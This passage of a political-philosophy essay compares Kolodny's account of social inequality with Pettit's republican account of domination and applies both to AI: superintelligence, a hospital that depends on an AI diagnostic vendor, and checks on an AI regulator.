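Someone's greater power doesn't subordinate another person until at least one of them responds to it. The stronger person may use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker person may submit, for example by feeling anxious about it or grateful that it hasn't been used.

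Even then, the inequality may be harmless because of what Kolodny calls tempering factors. A learner driver has to do as her instructor says, but only for an hour and only in the car. She can switch instructors, and the two are equals as citizens. Slavery and caste are at the other extreme, because they last, affect most of life and are very hard to escape. In another review, *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) thinks this is the most systematic account so far of what social inequality is.

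Sharp has doubts about the foundations of the complaint of inferiority. Claims to improvement rest on familiar interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but Kolodny doesn't identify a comparable interest behind claims against inferiority. It also isn't obvious why being under someone's power and getting less respect should give rise to the same kind of complaint.

### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

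Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate one another, and he considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. If that is right, an AI system can't make anyone its inferior either, however powerful it is. Under a benevolent superintelligence that no human controlled, nobody would be subordinated, because everyone would be equally under something that isn't a person. Kolodny's main complaint would therefore not apply, though he allows that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable in itself.

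When an institution has power, Kolodny looks for the people behind it. The state, in a phrase that Sharp quotes, is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He could likewise look for the managers behind a courier's app. But there may be no such people, as with the automata that outlive their legislator in Blunt's example. The approach then has the odd consequence that if software like that replaced an arrogant benefits officer, the claimants would no longer be anyone's inferiors, however helpless they were.

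People who care about equality may still have reason to prefer officials to software. Branford's *Dehumanising Borders* asks whether AI could make border controls more equal without making reform too expensive, and objects to its use on egalitarian grounds. Kolodny can criticise the system as well as the people in charge of it, and in *Replies* is sympathetic to changing the "material and symbolic frameworks" of society so that they don't give some people more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. A bank that answers rich customers through a person and everybody else through a chatbot might be part of an unequal framework of this kind.

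### Pettit's reply

Kolodny thinks that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person. Pettit answers that they refer to power. A slave may resent ranking below her master, but surely her main complaint is that she is at his mercy. Pettit accepts that slavery and caste motivate both theories, but denies that this favours Kolodny's. Quoting the philosopher Jake Zuehl, he says that what is wrong with slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", so defenders of each theory can find their own complaint in them.

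Pettit's main objection is that people can end subordination by changing their attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. Pettit argues that if subordination is the problem, Torvald can fix it by feeling only goodwill toward Nora and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could also end her subordination by defying him, so she would be partly to blame if she submitted. A republican would demand a change in the law, whatever the couple's attitudes.

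The example is a little unfair to Kolodny. On Pettit's own summary, the weaker person's submission is enough for subordination, so if Nora is still anxious or grateful, Torvald's regret doesn't end hers. But the objection holds if Torvald refuses to use his power and Nora stops caring about it, because a court would still take his side if he changed his mind.

Pettit's theory fits most of the AI cases better than Kolodny's. Companies hold much of the power, and the people under it often don't know about it. The schoolteacher whose browsing history a technician has read doesn't feel inferior to him, and the technician may take no pleasure in what he knows. Kolodny's theory also doesn't directly explain what is wrong with living under a superintelligence.

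His theory is more useful when nobody threatens to interfere but some people count for less. If AI agents let the rich win every planning dispute and get every appointment first, poorer neighbours may remain secure in their basic liberties and still have reason to object. A republican would have to stretch the word "domination" to cover this case.

### A hospital that depends on its supplier

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may have to choose between patients' welfare and their security against someone else's power. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for such a system, MAI-DxO, which directs several AI agents that question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported these scores on simulated cases:

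| Cases | AI system | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors worked alone with reference materials, and the comparison left out the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

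Suppose a small hospital with no specialists sees 1,000 such emergency patients a year, and that the scores hold in practice. With a system of this kind, it would get 800 diagnoses right instead of 470, a gain of 330. The imaginary vendor can withdraw the system at will. By then the hospital's doctors would be out of practice and get only 370 right, 100 fewer than before they had the system. If *p* is the chance that the hospital spends a given year without it, the expected gain is

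*330 × (1 − p) − 100 × p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 77%. If the real gain were only 110 diagnoses, the limit would still be about 52%. So on welfare grounds the hospital should sign the contract even if it thinks the vendor is quite unreliable.

Republicans might disagree about whether the vendor dominates the patients, since by withdrawing its system it would only stop helping them, not attack them. Tom O'Shea, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, worries that a theory focused on interference will miss what he calls "assistive arbitrary power". Sick people can be at the mercy of someone who may fail to provide what they need. In this hospital, withdrawal could also be called interference for a more ordinary reason, because once the hospital's own doctors have lost their skills, it leaves patients worse off than if the vendor had never come.

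If the vendor does dominate them, the answer for the hospital depends on how one combines domination with welfare.

| | Domination is the only test | Domination has priority | Domination is one harm among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the 330 diagnoses count? | No | Only in choosing between contracts that don't dominate patients | Yes |
| Should the hospital sign this contract? | No | No | Probably |
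| What would be the best contract? | Any that puts a check on the vendor | The most accurate system whose vendor is under a check | The best balance of accuracy and security |

Using domination as the only test is hard to defend, because it gives the hospital no reason to prefer an accurate system to a useless one if both vendors are under equally good checks. Giving domination priority avoids this problem, since the hospital can choose the more accurate system once its patients are secure. But if negotiating a better contract takes six months, the delay leads to about 165 more wrong diagnoses. A strict priority rule requires the hospital to accept the delay, however many patients die as a result.

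Weighing the harms allows the hospital to sign now and negotiate later. But the benefits of AI may keep growing and outweigh the loss of security every time. Each hospital in a country might reasonably decide that 330 diagnoses justified its own dependence, until one vendor could stop diagnosis across the country without anyone having weighed that power as a whole. A government that wants to weigh harms properly therefore has to consider the contracts together.

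Weighing still seems the best of the three approaches, because preventable deaths have to count. But someone who takes this view should also try to reduce the vendor's power. The contract could require a year's notice before withdrawal and let the hospital keep running its existing copy. Doctors could diagnose some patients without the system to keep up their skills. These safeguards would remove much of the vendor's power with few additional missed diagnoses.

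But a contract with the vendor may not be enough, because the vendor may depend on another company. Microsoft's diagnostic system got its best results with models from OpenAI, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). A hospital with a similar product would need some assurance that the supplier of the underlying model couldn't withdraw it overnight.

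### Who checks the regulator?

If the vendor refuses these terms, the state could impose them through a regulator. Suppose the regulator can also block any AI model it considers dangerous. If it needs no evidence and nobody can appeal, it has the same kind of power as the vendor, but over every developer and every hospital. A hospital director would have good reason not to criticise the regulator in public.

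Pettit's remedies for state power can apply to a regulator, which should enforce general, stable and public rules that treat similar cases alike. Independent courts should be able to overrule it. A decision to block a company's model can pass Pettit's tough-luck test even if the official had a bad motive, such as dislike of the company, provided that the proper procedure would have led to the same result without that motive.

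Kolodny would impose similar conditions on officials. One that Wilson highlights is "Least Discretion", which requires officials to exercise no more discretion than the reasons for having their office justify. An AI regulator that exists to prevent disasters could therefore block a model that helps people make nerve gas, but not one that gives bad financial advice. Pettit points out that Kolodny may intend such conditions as ideals for officials to follow rather than limits that others enforce. Republicans need enforced limits, because a regulator restrained only by its own choice still dominates people, as a kindly master does.

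Elections alone would not be enough. Sharp considers the objection that a bondsman who joins a million others in choosing their next master is still in bondage. He thinks Kolodny can answer it, because Kolodny also relies on limits such as Least Discretion. But more democratic control may conflict with other safeguards. Wilson notes that independent judges and central bankers arguably limit voters' power to direct the state. Likewise, an AI regulator that ministers can't bully is harder for voters to direct.

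Regulators also need to act quickly, sometimes on evidence that would be dangerous to publish. One compromise would let the regulator block a model for two weeks on its own authority and require a court's approval to extend the block. The regulator would still have some unchecked power, but only for two weeks at a time, and the law could stop it from renewing the block on the same grounds.

Someone also has to check the court. Kolodny argues that if the people as a whole can check the state, they can also lift the check and let the state attack whomever they like. Pettit replies that a shared plan for one thing doesn't give people a shared plan for its opposite. Drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to coordinate an attack on cyclists. Citizens may have procedures for replacing a government that abuses its regulator without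 having one for shutting down a particular company. The reply is weaker if a party can win an election by promising to shut that company down, in which case courts would have to stop the party from keeping its promise.

### Less domination or none

Even a well-designed regulator may leave someone under unchecked power. Whether that can be acceptable depends on whether the aim is to minimise total domination or never to impose any.

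Suppose criminals use illegal AI models to blackmail people and have a million at their mercy. The government could stop them by letting inspectors search the homes and computers of 10,000 programmers whenever they like. Someone who wants to minimise domination has a strong reason to agree, since far more people would escape domination than would fall under it. Someone who thinks the state must never impose domination has to refuse, even though this leaves the million at the criminals' mercy. If the inspectors could do their work with a court's warrant for each search, both could agree, so the two views conflict only when an adequate check on the state's power would make the remedy fail.

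The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a state aiming to minimise domination might have to hold back people who are unusually strong or persuasive. A state aiming never to impose domination might instead do too little, since it could be barred from setting up any regulator until every check on the regulator was in place. In the meantime, the vendor could do as it liked with the hospital.

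Taken literally, the aim of minimising domination also has the absurd implication that the virus improved matters by killing everyone, because this reduced total domination to zero. Republicans can avoid this by aiming for people to enjoy security, which requires there to be people. A rule against imposing domination has no such implication, but the laboratory didn't break that rule either, since it was under everyone's control.
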